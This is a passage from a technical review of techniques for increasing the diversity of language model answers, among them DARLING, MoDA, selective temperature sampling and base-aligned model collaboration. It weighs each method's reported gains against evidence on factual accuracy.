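The diversity reward explains only part of the increase in win rates. DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and that change alone raised the 8B model's win rate under GRPO from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. It barely affected diversity, which rose from 2.08 to 2.28. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING scored slightly below GRPO, at 31.1 against 33.9 per cent, though the margins of error overlap.

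The classifier's focus on meaning mattered, because rewarding unusual four-word sequences instead gave a similar win rate but only 3.59 different answers. In mathematics, that reward also led models to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was.

In DARLING's experiments on competition mathematics, an automatic checker gave wrong solutions a reward of zero, however unusual they were. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 26.9 per cent accuracy when trained with DARLING and 23.4 per cent with GRPO. Its pass@128 was 61.0 per cent with DARLING and 53.4 per cent with GRPO. This is good evidence that rewarding variety needn't reduce accuracy when the checker is reliable.

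DARLING's higher pass@128 shows that the model could solve more problems, but it is weaker evidence of varied solutions, because the model may have used the same approach to a problem each time. Li and colleagues use pass@k as their measure of diversity in mathematics, but Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out that it depends only on how often a model solves each problem. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with GRPO and, separately, by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct solutions. The GRPO model's correct solutions were about 15 per cent less varied in wording than the fine-tuned model's, yet pass@32 was about 97 per cent for both.

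Factual questions would be a harder test of the method, but Li and colleagues didn't include any closed-book ones. If seven of eight answers give the same correct date, each of the seven differs from only one other answer and has a diversity of 0.14, while the eighth, with a wrong date, has a diversity of 1. A checker that scores the wrong answer zero prevents any harm, but a reward model that scores it 0.8 despite the mistake would make it by far the best-rewarded answer.

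### Numbered roles

The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which appeared in September, lets a developer switch variety on and off. It is called MoDA, for mode-conditioned diversity alignment. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt six times, with system prompts from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The reward has three parts:

- a quality score from a reward model
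- a diversity score, which is the distance in meaning to the most similar of the other five answers
- penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors.

An answer receives the diversity score only if its quality passes a threshold based on the starting model's answers to the same prompt. When the researchers rewarded diversity alone, the model's accuracy collapsed in the varied mode.

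On held-out open-ended prompts, the average embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482. The trained model gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, compared with about 18 before training. Some of the improvement comes from the role numbers, but training produced 77 per cent more diversity than giving the same numbers to the untrained model. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its diversity rose further, but its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

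A user who wants a fact can leave out the role, and the model then answers in its standard mode. Someone still has to decide which requests get a role. One borderline case is the paper's example request for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles produced six different titles, three of which began with "The Night", and probably not all of them often appear in such lists.

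*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also adds a diversity score to the reward. It reports about 30 per cent more clusters of distinct answers in role-play with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Its knowledge measures mainly concern the characters the models play.

### Choosing where to sample

Decoding methods can vary the amount of randomness without retraining the language model. *REAL Sampling* (2024) describes a decoding method that aims to improve both factuality and diversity. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes an added layer that learns which temperature to use for each prompt or token, since creative and factual requests suit different temperatures. This method outperformed every fixed temperature across tasks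 that included story writing and school mathematics.

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, look for the positions in an answer where sampling does damage. They define the risk at each position:

**Sampling risk = accuracy with greedy decoding from here on − average accuracy with one sampled token, then greedy decoding**

In one of their examples, a model calculating the total cost of sports equipment is about to write the price of some football boots. It gives 20 a probability of 0.68 and 30 a probability of 0.32. Only 20 leads to the right total, so the sampling risk is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. At a temperature of 3, the risk would rise to 0.44.

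A small classifier learns to predict risky positions from the model's internal activations. The decoder takes the most likely token at those positions and samples at a high temperature elsewhere. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers plotted accuracy against the variety of wording among correct solutions and measured the area under the curve. Min-p sampling, their main comparison, keeps only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one.

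| Problems | Min-p | Entropy-based temperature | Selective sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K with changed names and numbers | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Competition pre-algebra | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The entropy-based method's weak result matters for factual recall because high entropy can mean either that many continuations are fine or that the model doesn't know which one is right. The classifier learns to distinguish these cases by training on problems with known answers. It could also improve on factual-nucleus sampling, which relies only on a token's position in the sentence.

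Troshin and colleagues didn't train the classifier on factual questions, but they tested selective sampling on MMLU-Pro questions about law, history, philosophy and psychology, where it slightly improved the balance between accuracy and variety. The model answers these multiple-choice questions after writing out its reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about open recall.

### Combining a base model with an aligned one

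Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, use a base model for variety and its post-trained ("aligned") version for quality. In a preliminary test, Llama-3-8B and its aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both gave ten answers to each open-ended chat prompt. The base model's answers had 8.13 different meanings on average, compared with 2.58 for the aligned model's, but their average reward was 1.28, compared with 7.62 for the aligned model's.

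The reward ratio is hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would keep the same ranking but reduce the ratio to about 1.6. The count of meanings also includes bad answers.

BACo switches between a base model and an aligned model within one answer. In the best version, the aligned model writes punctuation and formatting. For other words, the base model writes if its most likely token has a probability below a threshold, and otherwise the aligned model writes. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text, and the answers are usually more varied.

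Wang and colleagues combined 11 diversity measures with two quality measures and found that BACo achieved a joint improvement of 21.3 per cent over earlier decoding methods. On NoveltyBench prompts, human raters gave BACo's answers an average quality of 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the aligned model's, and judged BACo's more diverse in 79 per cent of comparisons.

Much of the benefit may come just from mixing the models. In one test, switching between them at random scored 0.451 on the main summary measure, close to the best version's 0.474. The gap was larger on measures of meaning, where random switching scored 0.409 and the best version scored 0.452.

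BACo's rule could reduce factual accuracy, because it uses the base model to add variety wherever that model is uncertain. If the base model gives 1687 a probability of 0.4 as the date of the *Principia* and the threshold is 0.5, the base model writes the date and gets it wrong 60 per cent of the time. The aligned model might have given 1687 a probability of 0.9. On school mathematics, BACo produced more varied answers than the aligned model at similar accuracy, but Wang and colleagues didn't test closed-book questions.

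### The evidence on factual accuracy

*Forty Shades of Blue*, which also trains Qwen3-8B with DivPO and DARLING, comes closest to comparing knowledge across these methods. The table shows results without written reasoning.

| Training | Embedding distance | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 82.0% | 22.2% |
| DARLING, WildChat prompts | 0.185 | 55.0% | 43.2% |
| DARLING, mixed prompts | 0.203 | 63.0% | 52.4% |
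| DivPO | 0.274 | 81.0% | 37.7% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 81.0% | 57.9% |

In the reported results, DivPO and MoDA made answers more varied and barely reduced MMLU accuracy, while DARLING reduced it a lot. But the scores probably measure more than knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 16 per cent on the same test before training, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so some answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. Every MMLU score in the paper is a whole number, which suggests a sample of 100 questions. The researchers also measured MoDA's diversity with roles and its accuracy without them, so the table doesn't show how accurate the model is when it uses roles.

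Springer and colleagues didn't test annotation-anchored training on closed-book recall either. Reward models and win rates can't replace that test, because a biography with one wrong date may still read better than a dull but accurate one.

Researchers could check recall with little compute by testing each model on short-answer TriviaQA questions before and after training. They would need to sample the answers at the same settings used to measure diversity, because greedy decoding might not show a loss of accuracy that occurs at those settings.

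| Method | Diversity measure | Reported gain | Factual test by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Different entries in profiles; different words in keyword lists | 8.5% → 54.1%; 74.6% more words (both compared with DPO) | None |
| SPL | Embedding distance, disagreement and variety of content | Better balance with quality than DPO at varied temperatures | MMLU and TruthfulQA |
| DARLING | Answers with different meanings | 2.08 → 5.49 (8B model, compared with GRPO) | None |
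| MoDA | Embedding distance | 0.132 → 0.482 (compared with the starting model) | MMLU, TruthfulQA and other benchmarks |
| Selective sampling | Varied wording among correct solutions | Area under the curve 0.38 → 0.42 on GSM8K (compared with min-p) | Four MMLU-Pro subjects |
| BACo | 11 measures of wording and meaning | 21.3%, jointly with quality | None |
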